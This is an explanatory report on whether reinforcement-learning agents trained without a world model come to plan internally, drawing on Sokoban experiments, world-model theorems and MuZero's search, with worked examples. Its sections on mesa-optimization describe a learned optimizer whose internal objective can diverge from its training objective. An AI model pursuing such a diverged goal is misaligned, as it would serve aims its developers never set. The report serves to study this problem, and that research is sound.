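# Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning agents: which are only optimized, and which also optimize

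## The question, the terms and the puzzle game used to study it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The system, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a board game or a simulated warehouse, and a training algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. This training is an optimization process because the algorithm searches a huge space of possible settings and keeps the ones that earn more. Every agent trained this way has been optimized, but it may or may not optimize when it runs after training. For example, a chess program that works through thousands of continuations before each move is optimizing, while a lookup table that pairs each position with a fixed reply is not, even if the replies are good.

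Researchers long sorted agents into these two groups by how engineers had built them. By convention, agents with an explicit model of their environment were said to plan when choosing an action, and the game-playing system MuZero is the standard example. Agents that learned without such a model were thought to have only trained reflexes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) challenge that division in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They report that a network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban with no explicit model forms plans internally and acts on them. If they are right, an outsider cannot tell from the name of a training method which kind of agent it produced, and has to test the agent.

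### Basic terms

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (in a board game, the position of every piece) and takes an action. A new state follows, together with a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment onward, usually with a discount on later ones:

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Bush and colleagues set it to 0.97, so a reward of 10 twenty steps away counts for about 5.4 now.

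A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In most current agents it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy. An action value, written Q(s, a), estimates the return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that.

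A model of the environment predicts the results of an action, such as the next state and the reward. Machine-learning researchers also call any trained network a "model", but in this report the word always means a model of the environment. Model-free learning adjusts a policy or a value estimate directly from experienced rewards, without building or using a separate model. Model-based learning uses an explicit model in training, in acting or in both. The programmer supplies this model or the agent learns it.

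### Three agents in one maze

A small maze has a fork at its entrance. The left passage leads to room A and the right passage to room B. Each room has a left and a right exit, and each exit leads to a box of food. Room A's boxes hold 5 units (left) and 1 unit (right), and room B's hold 3 (left) and 2 (right). Food is the reward, walking carries no penalty, and later rewards are not discounted. The best route is to go left at the fork and left again in room A.

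The table agent stores six numbers, one action value for each choice in each of the three places. All six start at zero. After every step it corrects one of them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the best stored value in the next state s′. The step size α sets how much of that gap to close. With α = 0.5, the first trip through the left exit of room A raises that entry from 0 to 2.5. The entry for "left at the fork" stays at 0 until the second trip, when it rises to 1.25, because the food's value spreads back through the table one step per trip. After enough trips, the fork entries settle at 5 for left and 3 for right, and from then on the agent picks the direction with the larger entry.

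The search agent has learned a model instead of storing such totals. The model is a list of facts of the form "left at the fork leads to room A" and "the left exit of room A yields 5". At the fork, a search program uses this list to add up the food along each of the four routes, and the agent takes the first step of the route with the most.

The network agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries some of its internal activity forward from one moment to the next. It receives a picture of the maze and outputs action probabilities. Training made an action more likely when the reward that followed was higher than the network's own value estimate had predicted, and less likely when it was lower. Nobody programmed the network to search or gave it a model. It also moves left twice, but its weights have no labels that would explain why.

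An observer who only watches the maze cannot tell the three agents apart. Suppose the experimenter empties the 5-unit box, places each agent beside it so that it registers the empty box, and then returns it to the fork. The search agent has corrected one line of its model, so its next search finds that the best result is the 3 units behind room B, and it immediately turns right. The table agent's entry for the fork is still 5, so it walks left and has to make the trip repeatedly before its numbers fall. The network agent's description isn't enough to predict what it will do.

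People often run together three questions about such agents, and the maze pulls them apart.

| Agent | How did training produce it? | What does it compute when it acts? | How does it respond to the emptied box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of action values | Model-free | Reads stored values, takes the largest | Slowly, after repeated trips |
| Search with a learned model | Model-based | Compares routes by predicted food | At once |
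| Recurrent network | Model-free | Unknown | Unknown |

The two agents share a training label, but this does not justify copying the top row into the bottom one. Farquhar and colleagues' TreeQN agent learns by Q-learning, the same update rule as the table agent's, yet its network runs a tree search every time it computes an action value. Engineers can also do the reverse, using a model only during training and then deploying a policy that never uses it. A quick response to change does not prove that the agent compared routes, either. If the network's training had included many mazes with emptied boxes, it might have learned a rule such as "after an empty box on the left, go right", which gives the correct turn without any search.

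### What makes a system an optimizer

The vocabulary for the middle column of that table comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, policies, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible network weights for ones that improve a stated objective. A planning algorithm is also an optimizer because it searches through plans.

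"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by the algorithm it runs internally, regardless of its visible behaviour. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but runs no search. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs and found one that works. Most image classifiers are similar, since training reduced their error rate but they generally don't optimize anything themselves.

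Hubinger and colleagues grant that any system has a "behavioral objective" in a thin sense, because one can always write a function that awards 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. A cap that behaves as if its goal were to hold water has such an objective, and so does a brick. Having one therefore does not distinguish systems that search from those that do not.

When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process, typically some form of gradient descent, the base optimizer. They call the network the mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below". The term refers to the whole network, not to an agent inside it, and applies when the algorithm that the network's weights implement is a search. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects among networks, which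 in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. The mesa-objective is the criterion by which the network selects among its own options. Programmers write only the base objective, so the two can differ. If the fullest boxes in every training maze were also the brightest, a network that searched for bright boxes would have scored as well as one that searched for food.

In the maze, the search agent is clearly an optimizer, with four routes as its search space and total food as its objective. But a programmer wrote its search, whereas Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with search that arises through training. The table agent is a borderline case. It picks the larger of two stored numbers, which could be called a search through a space of two. But the routes were weighed during training, and the agent's computation at the fork involves neither routes nor outcomes. To apply the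 definition to the network agent, an investigator would look for candidates, a score, and a procedure that uses the score to choose among them.

### What counts as planning

Planning is the form of optimization that matters most for agents that act over many steps, and researchers have defined it in at least three ways. Under the traditional definition, an agent plans if it uses an explicit model to look ahead at possible future situations and chooses its actions accordingly. The network agent cannot plan in this sense, whatever happens inside it, because it has no separate model.

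Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, thought this too restrictive. They asked whether a definition should deny that a deep network is planning if it has been trained on examples until it imitates a planning program almost perfectly in a hard domain. They took what they called a "behaviourist approach", which sets aside the inner workings and lists three properties that a planning agent should show. First, it should generalize with relative ease to new situations, because a planner can work out an answer on the spot, while a simple learned mapping would need training on something similar. Second, it should learn from relatively little data, since the rules of a game are often easier to learn than the value of every position. Third, it should do better when it has more time to compute.

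These properties are useful because anyone who can run the agent can measure them. But as the bottle cap example shows, behaviour that looks like the product of a search may have another source. Bush and colleagues raise this doubt about the networks that Guez and colleagues studied, which might rely on complex learned heuristics that happen to resemble planning in the environments where researchers tested them.

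Their own standard brings the mechanism back in without the demand for a separate model. By a plan they mean a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans, on their account, if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

The conditions do not depend on how the agent makes its predictions. Bush and colleagues point out that other fields describe planning in similar ways. Classical AI treats it as the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists speak of selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. The conditions are deliberately limited to decision-time planning, which means comparing possible future actions to choose the next one. They exclude background planning, in which a model helps to improve a policy between decisions or during training.

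The search agent in the maze meets all three conditions, and the table agent fails the first. Each condition needs different evidence. Finding a record of future actions inside the network would help test the first condition, but the rest of the network might not use that record. Testing the third therefore requires an experiment that alters the record and checks whether the behaviour changes to match. The second condition is the hardest to pin down. Bush and colleagues look for signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans, but it is fair to ask how much a network must predict before "evaluates" is the right word. They describe their account as pragmatic, and it seems best to use it that way.

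From here on, this report uses "planning" without qualification in Bush and colleagues' sense and "optimizer" in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The definitions overlap, but a network could meet only one of them. It could run an internal search unrelated to future actions, which would make it an optimizer but not a planner. Or it could form and revise plans without containing anything that an investigator could identify as an explicit objective. Guez and colleagues' three properties remain useful as evidence.

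### Sokoban

Most of the experiments on model-free planning use Sokoban, a puzzle game played on a grid of walls and open floor. The player moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time, and has to get every box onto a target square. Any box can go on any target. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box is in the way, neither the player nor the box moves. The player can't pull boxes.

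The game is hard to play by instinct because the player can push boxes but not pull them. To push a box to the right, the player must stand on its left. A box in a corner can never be moved, because two of the four pushes would drive it into a wall and the other two would need the player to stand where a wall is. Two boxes side by side against a wall lock each other in the same way. A box against the outer edge of the board can slide along that edge but never leave it, so if no target lies there the level is lost. A subtler mistake is to push boxes in the wrong order. A box pushed onto the nearest target may block the only passage to the other targets. In all these cases, the push that makes the level unsolvable can look like progress, and the player may make dozens more moves before the mistake becomes apparent.

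*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of how one trained network plays the game, cites this irreversibility as a reason Sokoban demands long-term planning and has become a popular benchmark. Under the usual rewards, which Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues used, the agent receives 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. An episode stops after about 120 steps if the level is unsolved. An agent that solves a four-box level in 50 moves without pushing a box off a target collects 4 + 10 − 0.5 = 13.5 before discounting. One that places three boxes and jams the fourth collects about 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, so a single careless push can lose the agent most of the reward.

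Sokoban is also hard in the mathematical sense. Culberson proved in a technical report, *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (1997), that it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with no limit on time and with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Complete" means that Sokoban is in the class and that every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently, so a fast general method for Sokoban would give a fast method for all of them. Computer scientists know of no such method and widely believe none exists. Culberson's proof shows how to build, out of walls and boxes, a puzzle that imitates a computer with a finite memory tape. The puzzle can be solved exactly when the computer halts and accepts its input, and the number of moves in the solution grows in step with the length of the computation.

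People sometimes draw more from this result than it supports. It concerns boards of unlimited size, whereas the levels in these experiments are small. An open area of 8 by 8 squares allows at most about 38 million arrangements of four boxes and one player, few enough for an ordinary computer to search, and interior walls reduce the number further. The small game is a good test of a network because the walls change from level to level, so remembered solutions to one level are of little use on the next. The network has only a brief computation before each move to deal with a layout it has never seen.

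### The Boxoban levels

Such a test needs many levels. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released a large public collection, *boxoban levels*, which most later work uses. Every level is a 10 by 10 board with four boxes and four targets. Bush and colleagues describe the same boards as 8 by 8 because they remove the outer ring of wall.

| Set | Number of levels | How Guez and colleagues chose them |
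|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 for training, 100,000 for validation, 1,000 for testing | Straight from a random level generator, minus repeats |
| Medium | 450,000 for training, 50,000 for validation | Newly generated levels that a weak network failed ten times |
| Hard | 3,332 | Levels from a separate medium set that a stronger network failed ten times |

Both filtering networks are Deep Repeated ConvLSTMs (DRCs), a recurrent design that can make several passes over the board before each move. Guez and colleagues filtered the medium set with the smallest version, which has one layer and makes one pass per move, and they wiped its memory after every step. For the hard set they used a version with three layers and three passes, trained on both unfiltered and medium levels until it solved around 85% of them.

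"Medium" and "hard" describe difficulty for particular networks, so a level that defeats a DRC may not be difficult for a person or a conventional search program. When another DRC does badly on the hard set, this is partly because Guez and colleagues picked levels that a DRC had failed to solve. The weak network used a single pass per move and had no memory of its earlier computation, yet it still solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels. A high score on those levels is therefore poor evidence of long deliberation. A high score on the medium levels is better evidence, because the weak network failed on them. The whole board is visible at every step, so the player needs no memory to know where the boxes are. If memory helps on these levels, a likely reason is that it lets the network continue a computation it had already begun.

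### The order of the tests

Someone judging a trained agent can start with the evidence that is easiest to get, the training label. They can then read the code to see whether the agent has a model, and whether it uses the model before each move or used it only in training. Where the planner is a separate part, as in MuZero, an experimenter can switch it off and measure how much performance the agent loses.

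Investigators need other methods to tell whether a network plans when it has no separable planner. They can hold the agent still for a few moves, so that it computes for longer on the same board, and see whether it then solves more levels. They can also change a single reward or rule and check whether choices elsewhere change at once. Both tests look only at behaviour, so a clever heuristic could also explain the results. Investigators with access to the network's internal activations can train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a chosen fact from those activations, and then alter the activations to see whether the behaviour changes to match. With more work, they can trace the weights and work out the algorithm. Bush and colleagues did their probing only on Sokoban, so tests on other tasks come next. Only then is there enough evidence to ask whether a learned planner is a mesa-optimizer,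 and how the answer affects arguments about safety.

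## What the label "model-free" tells you about a trained agent

The label "model-free" describes how training changed the network's weights, not what the network now computes with them, which is what an investigator wants to know. The update rule behind the Sokoban results shows how different the two are.

### One update, with numbers

Guez and colleagues trained their networks with an actor-critic method. The network has two outputs, a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the return (the critic). After an action, training moves the weights in the direction

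(g − v) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | h)

Here h is the history of observations up to that moment, a is the action the agent took, and θ is the network's weights. The network gave that action probability π_θ(a | h). The gradient, ∇_θ log π_θ(a | h), is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely. The return that followed is estimated by g, and v is the return the critic had predicted. Subtracting v makes the updates less noisy.

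Suppose a network gives the four moves in Sokoban these probabilities: up 0.1, down 0.2, left 0.3, right 0.4. The critic predicts a return of 6.0. The agent happens to pick left, which costs 0.01, and on the next move it pushes a box onto a target, for a reward of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. Training cuts the record off there and lets the critic's estimate for the new position, say 7.5, stand in for all later rewards. With a discount of 0.97,

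g = −0.01 + 0.97 × 0.99 + 0.97² × 7.5 ≈ 8.0

so g − v is 2.0. The network computes its probabilities from four scores, one per move. With the standard formula for doing this (a softmax), the gradient is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the score of the chosen move, and −0.1, −0.2 and −0.4 for the scores of up, down and right. Multiplying by 2.0 and by a step size of 0.1 raises the score for left by 0.14 and lowers the others by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. The probability of left goes from 0.30 to about 0.34. If g had been 4.0, the same arithmetic would have cut it to about 0.26.

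In the real network these scores depend on many weights, and backpropagation adjusts all of them, including the recurrent weights used in earlier passes. Guez and colleagues also correct for experience that came from a slightly older copy of the network, but the rule is essentially the same.

The formula contains neither the next state nor a prediction of it. It needs the probability of the chosen action and a way to differentiate that probability, and any differentiable network supplies both. The update strengthens the weights that produced the choice, whether the network chose left by matching a familiar pattern of walls or by working through four pushes internally. The rule favours one method over the other only through the return.

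### What the label settles

The usual definition of "model-free", which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also gives, excludes only an "extra" model of the environment, so an agent can meet it even if a model forms inside its policy network.

If an agent is called "model-free", nobody trained a separate model for it and no search program consults one. Usually no programmer wrote a search either, but the architecture is worth checking. ATreeC, the actor-critic version of the TreeQN agent, counts as model-free although its designers shaped the network like a search tree. The DRC, by contrast, consists of standard convolutional and recurrent parts. Model-free algorithms may also store past experience and replay it during training, which can have some of the effects of a model, as a later section on changed rewards explains. You can't tell from the label whether a generic network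 reacts to patterns or compares sequences of moves.

### Why training might produce a planner, and why it might not

Model-free training may produce a network that plans if planning increases return and gradient descent can reach it through small changes. A recurrent network can represent a planning procedure. For example, to find every square the player can reach, one can mark the player's square and then repeatedly mark each open square next to a marked one. After k rounds, every square within k moves is marked. A convolutional layer can do this kind of local calculation on all squares at once, and a recurrent network can repeat it. Training could then strengthen such a procedure because, as the update rule shows, it favours whatever increases return.

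The phrase "can get there" is the weak point, because a network may be able to represent a procedure that training never finds. Guez and colleagues trained several model-free networks on the unfiltered Sokoban levels, and the results depended heavily on the architecture.

| Network | Structure | Test levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent and convolutional, three passes per move | 80% | 99% |
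| ResNet | Deep convolutional, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Convolutional, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| 1D LSTM(3,3) | Recurrent, without the DRC's spatial layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Shaped like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Shaped like a dynamic-programming planner | 12% | 56% |

A large enough LSTM could also carry out the marking procedure, but the one in this comparison solved only 74% of the levels. The two networks designed for planning did worst. The structure of the VIN (value iteration network) apparently did not suit pushing boxes, but it did suit a simpler task, finding a path through a 32 by 32 grid of obstacles. The VIN learned that task fastest, solving 80% of the levels after a million steps, compared with the DRC's 30%.

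These figures measure success rather than planning, and a ResNet with no memory reached 96%. They do show that a network able to represent a good procedure won't necessarily learn one. Gradient descent follows small improvements, and a half-formed planner may get no more reward than no planner at all. Simple rules about walls and corners increase reward early in training, and once they solve most levels, a better procedure can add little. But Sokoban may reward planning gradually, since looking one push ahead avoids some dead ends and looking two pushes ahead avoids more. The argument shows that an agent could learn to plan, but not that it is likely to. A later section examines Bush and colleagues' evidence, taken from inside the network, that one DRC did learn to plan.

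### What competence alone implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes an agent that is good at many goals and proves a result about its policy that holds whatever the agent's architecture and training.

Their environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and rules that never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the full state and acts deterministically. Along with the history so far, it receives a goal, such as reaching a certain state on the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and a goal can offer alternatives ("do this sequence or that one"). The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has to satisfy a regret bound for every goal up to that depth:

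P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time.

Such a policy determines an approximate model of the environment, meaning the probability of each next state after each action, and the theorem's proof gives a method for extracting that model. Suppose that pulling a lever lights a lamp with an unknown probability p. An experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then pull the lever 100 times with the lamp lighting at most k times, or press a blue button and then pull the lever 100 times with the lamp lighting more than k times. The first press reveals which alternative the agent is pursuing. A perfect agent picks the likelier one, so it presses blue when k is small and red when k is large, and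 it switches at the median number of lights. If p is 0.3, the switch comes at k = 30, and the method's estimate is (30 − 0.5)/100 = 0.295. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model. The experimenter needs only the agent's first action for each goal and doesn't need to look inside the agent.

An imperfect agent may switch somewhat too early or too late, but the regret bound limits how far off it can be:

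|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each pull of the lever adds two subgoals, so 100 pulls make a goal of depth 201. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is then at most about 0.048, falling to 0.015 at depth 2,001. Depth can make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent (δ = 0.9) at depth 2,001 still gives an estimate within 0.046. For a rare event with p = 0.001, however, the bound at depth 201 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.003, three times the probability itself, so the agent may encode almost no information about that event.

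Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method in one randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. For the agents with the most experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals and so violated the regret bound. But these agents were model-based, and each chose its actions by consulting an explicit model it had learned. The extraction procedure used only those choices, so the experiment is a fair test of the procedure, but it gives no evidence that a network trained without a model has one inside.

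### Agents that escape the theorem

Richens and colleagues prove that agents with only immediate goals don't need a world model. If an agent only has to reach a given state on the very next step, it needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Its choices are also compatible with a world where all actions are equally good and the probability of success could be anything from 0 to 1. An observer therefore learns nothing about the probabilities from watching it choose.

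The theorem doesn't apply to the Sokoban networks either, though for a different reason, so it is no evidence of what a DRC has learned about pushing boxes. A DRC receives a board and no goal, so nobody can give it either-or choices. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that theorems of this kind all treat the agent as a mapping from a known task to a policy, and recover the agent's model by varying the task. Sokoban also breaks the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

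*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of the other assumptions, extending the result to agents that act partly at random and do not see the full state. For the random agents, δ must be below one half. Otherwise an agent could satisfy the bound by tossing a coin between red and blue for every k, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough, whereas the original proof uses goals that each combine an enormous number of sequences.

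The result for partial observability holds even in worlds where every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually pull the lever as often as it needs to. The agent can therefore make one informed choice, red or blue, and then move at random, which means that all the evidence about the lever is in that first choice. Cifuentes notes that the result could fail if delay were penalized, and that it does fail for goals about what the agent observes instead of the true state. If every state looks the same, an agent can be perfect at such goals and know nothing about the world behind its observations. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead assume that the environment restarts from time to time, and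 they recover a model of the agent's future observations.

### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it in any particular way, such as for planning. The maze from the previous section shows how a model can be present but unused. Suppose the table agent keeps one table of action values for the goal "reach room A" and another for "reach room B", with a reward of 1 for arriving. At the fork, the entry for left is 1 in the first table and 0 in the second. Anyone who compares the tables can work out that left leads to room A, but the agent never compares them. Given the goal of room A, it looks up the first table and goes left because left has the higher value. If the experimenter swapped the two passages, the agent would have to relearn each table separately, because it has no single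 record of where left leads.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, prove a general version of this. An action value combines the immediate reward with the value of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. One reward function gives too few equations to solve for those probabilities, but a rich enough set of reward functions gives a unique answer. In one test, they extracted a model from an agent that had learned to move Reacher, a simulated robot arm, to target positions. New policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at reaching target velocities, which the original agent had never practised. The agent's values clearly contained a lot of information about the arm, but it was the researchers who turned that information into new behaviour.

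All these theorems have the same gap because they depend only on which action the agent takes for each goal and history. Two agents that make identical choices yield identical models, even if one searches and the other looks up its answers. A lookup table could be small enough to store because the extraction needs far fewer goals than the total number possible. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 100 values of k for each, a table of 200,000 first moves, plus a stored route to each state, would answer every query the method makes. The total number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so it is reasonable to guess that a network of modest size that handles all of them computes its choices from something more compact, probably a model of the environment.

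Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set a standard that such a table would fail. They observe that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a list of move sequences, and they see no point in crediting it with a model of the game. For them, a network has a world model when some simple function, such as a linear one, can read a simplified state of the world from its internal activations. They add conditions to rule out trivial cases:

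- The model is learned if an equally simple function could not read the same facts from the input.
- It is emergent if an equally simple function could not read them from the output either.
- It is causal if some aspect of the output depends on it.

In Sokoban, the first condition rules out a box's current position, which is visible in the picture the network receives. The second rules out the agent's next move, which the network has to output anyway. The squares a box will cross twenty moves from now are a better thing to look for, since they are harder to infer from the picture or the next move.

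The causal condition distinguishes a model the network uses from one it only contains. Li and colleagues describe a network whose internal state has two parts. The first contains an accurate model of the world, but the later layers take their input only from the second. A probe would find the model in the first part, but deleting it would not change the network's behaviour. To rule this out, an experimenter has to alter the activations and check whether the output changes. Li and colleagues cite earlier researchers who did this with a network trained on product reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. The network generated negative text when they fixed that neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1.

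Richens and colleagues argue that using interventions to show that an agent has a model may be circular, because expecting sensible behaviour after an intervention is already close to assuming that the agent has a causal model. The objection is weaker when a probe has already found the information and the question is whether the network uses it, because a change in the output is then the evidence the experimenter needs.

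Even a network with a causal world model in Li and colleagues' sense may not plan. Their definition covers the state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to future work. A Sokoban network could hold an accurate internal map of the level and still choose every move by a fixed reaction to that map.

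## Finding out whether an agent plans during training or when it acts

Some model-based agents use their model before each move, while others use it only during training. Reading an agent's code is usually enough to tell which kind it is.

### Reading the code that chooses the action

The investigator lists every component that runs when the agent chooses an action and marks the ones that roll a model forward. Rolling a model forward means giving it an action that the agent has not taken, getting back a predicted state or reward, and using that prediction to judge the action or to look further ahead. The work goes in this order:

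1. Find the function that takes an observation and returns an action in the deployed agent. Training code often has its own version with other settings.
2. List everything this function calls, such as an encoder, a memory, a policy network, a value network, a model or a search loop.
3. At every call to a model, check whether the action that goes in is real or hypothetical.
4. Follow the predictions to the end of the function and check that the chosen action depends on them.
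5. Look for model calls in the training code too, and mark any model that appears only there.

In the maze, the table agent's list has one entry, the table. The search agent's list contains the search program and the model, which the program uses to simulate four routes.

The difference between planning during training and planning when acting can be a single line of the algorithm. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) gives listings for two agents built from the same parts: an encoder, a value network and a learned model. Apart from occasional random exploration, the decision-time agent runs a tree search with the model and takes the action with the best result. The background agent passes the current state to its value network and takes the action with the highest value. It uses its model only in later lines,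 which update the value network.

If a recurrent model in the agent's code receives only real observations and actions, it is serving as a memory of what the agent has seen, and running it at every step is not evidence of planning. Search settings can also differ between training and evaluation. Alver and Precup's tree-search agent, for example, expanded the most promising branches first during training but searched at random during evaluation.

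Some agents keep improving their policy in the background while they act, so the deployed system runs a model but doesn't use it to choose the current move. This is still background planning under the definition in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025), because it does not immediately improve the agent's next decision.

### How MuZero searches before each move

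Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero to play three board games and 57 Atari video games without giving it the rules. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched with a simulator that programmers had written. MuZero learns a replacement for the simulator, made of three neural networks:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

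rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The encoder h turns past observations into a hidden state s⁰, a set of numbers that represents the present situation. In Atari, its input is the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the value. Its probabilities for the present state are the policy prior. The investigator would mark g in the list of components, because it predicts the results of hypothetical actions.

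A Monte Carlo tree search uses these networks. It builds a tree of possible futures with s⁰ at the top and one branch for each action. For every branch, it records the number of visits N, the mean value Q found so far, and the prior probability P. It then makes many trips down the tree, called simulations, each with three stages.

The first stage is selection. At each node, the program follows the branch with the highest score:

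Q + cP √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

ΣN is the total number of visits to all branches at that node. The first term favours branches that have turned out well, and the second favours branches with a high prior and few visits. In MuZero, c grows from 1.25 to only about 1.29 after 800 visits, so a constant 1.25 is close enough for an example.

The program expands the tree when it reaches a branch it has not tried. It calls g once to get the reward and the hidden state at the end of that branch, calls f once to get the value and the priors for that state, and adds a new node.

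The last stage is backup. The program computes a return G for each branch on the path, from the discounted rewards predicted along the way and the discounted value of the new node. It averages this return into the branch's mean value and adds one to the visit count:

Q ← (N × Q + G) / (N + 1)

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari.

### A search worked by hand

Suppose MuZero is at a fork, and its policy prior gives left a probability of 0.8 and right 0.2. Its networks would value the left position at 0.3 and the right at 0.9, but the program computes each value only when it first visits that branch. Unvisited branches start with Q = 0. For simplicity, every later visit to a branch returns the same value, whereas a real search would go deeper each time. The example also skips the step that rescales Q values to between 0 and 1, which MuZero needs because Atari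 scores have no fixed range.

Before the first simulation ΣN is 0, so both scores are 0, and the prior breaks the tie in favour of left. That visit sets Q for left to 0.3. The scores for the second simulation are then:

left: 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.8 × √1 / 2 = 0.80

right: 0 + 1.25 × 0.2 × √1 / 1 = 0.25

The program goes left again, and continues as follows.

| Simulation | Score for left | Score for right | Branch taken |
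|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Left (tie) |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | Left |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.43 | Left |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Left |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.56 | Left |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.61 | Left |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.66 | Right |
| 9 | 0.65 | 1.25 | Right |
| 10 | 0.68 | 1.15 | Right |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.98 | Right |

Each visit to the left branch shrinks its bonus, while the bonus for the unvisited right branch grows with the total number of visits. At the eighth simulation the right branch scores higher, and the program finds the value of 0.9. It goes right on every remaining simulation through the twentieth, for a total of 7 visits to the left and 13 to the right.

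MuZero draws its move in proportion to these counts, so the search has increased the probability of going right from 20% under the prior to 65%. Late in Atari training, Schrittwieser and colleagues raised the counts to the fourth power before drawing, which would make that probability 92%.

With a budget of seven simulations, the search would have visited only the left branch, and the agent would have gone left. Code can therefore contain a search loop that doesn't change the prior's choice, so the investigator should record how many simulations the deployed agent runs. A longer search also returns to branches it had stopped visiting. At the 29th simulation, the score for left is again the higher one, at 0.961 to 0.960. If that visit reached a deeper position and brought back a return of 0.7, the backup would raise the mean for left from 0.3 to (7 × 0.3 + 0.7) / 8 = 0.35.

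MuZero meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning because it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted rewards and values, and bases its move on the result. It is also an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, though engineers wrote its search procedure.

### How MuZero learns its model

In training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the first position, and rolls the model forward for five steps with the actions that the agent really took. At each step, training compares the predictions with what happened in the recording:

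loss = Σₖ [ l_r(u_{t+k}, rᵏ) + l_v(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + l_p(π_{t+k}, pᵏ) ] + λ‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to 5, and each l measures the gap between a target and a prediction. The reward target u is the reward the agent received. In board games, the value target z is the final result. In Atari, it is the discounted reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. The policy target π is the set of visit proportions from the search the agent ran at that point. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

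At the fork, the policy target is 0.35 for left and 0.65 for right, while the network predicted 0.8 and 0.2. Training lowers the network's score for left in proportion to the difference, 0.45, and raises the score for right by the same amount. The next time MuZero reaches a similar fork, its prior will give left a lower probability before search begins.

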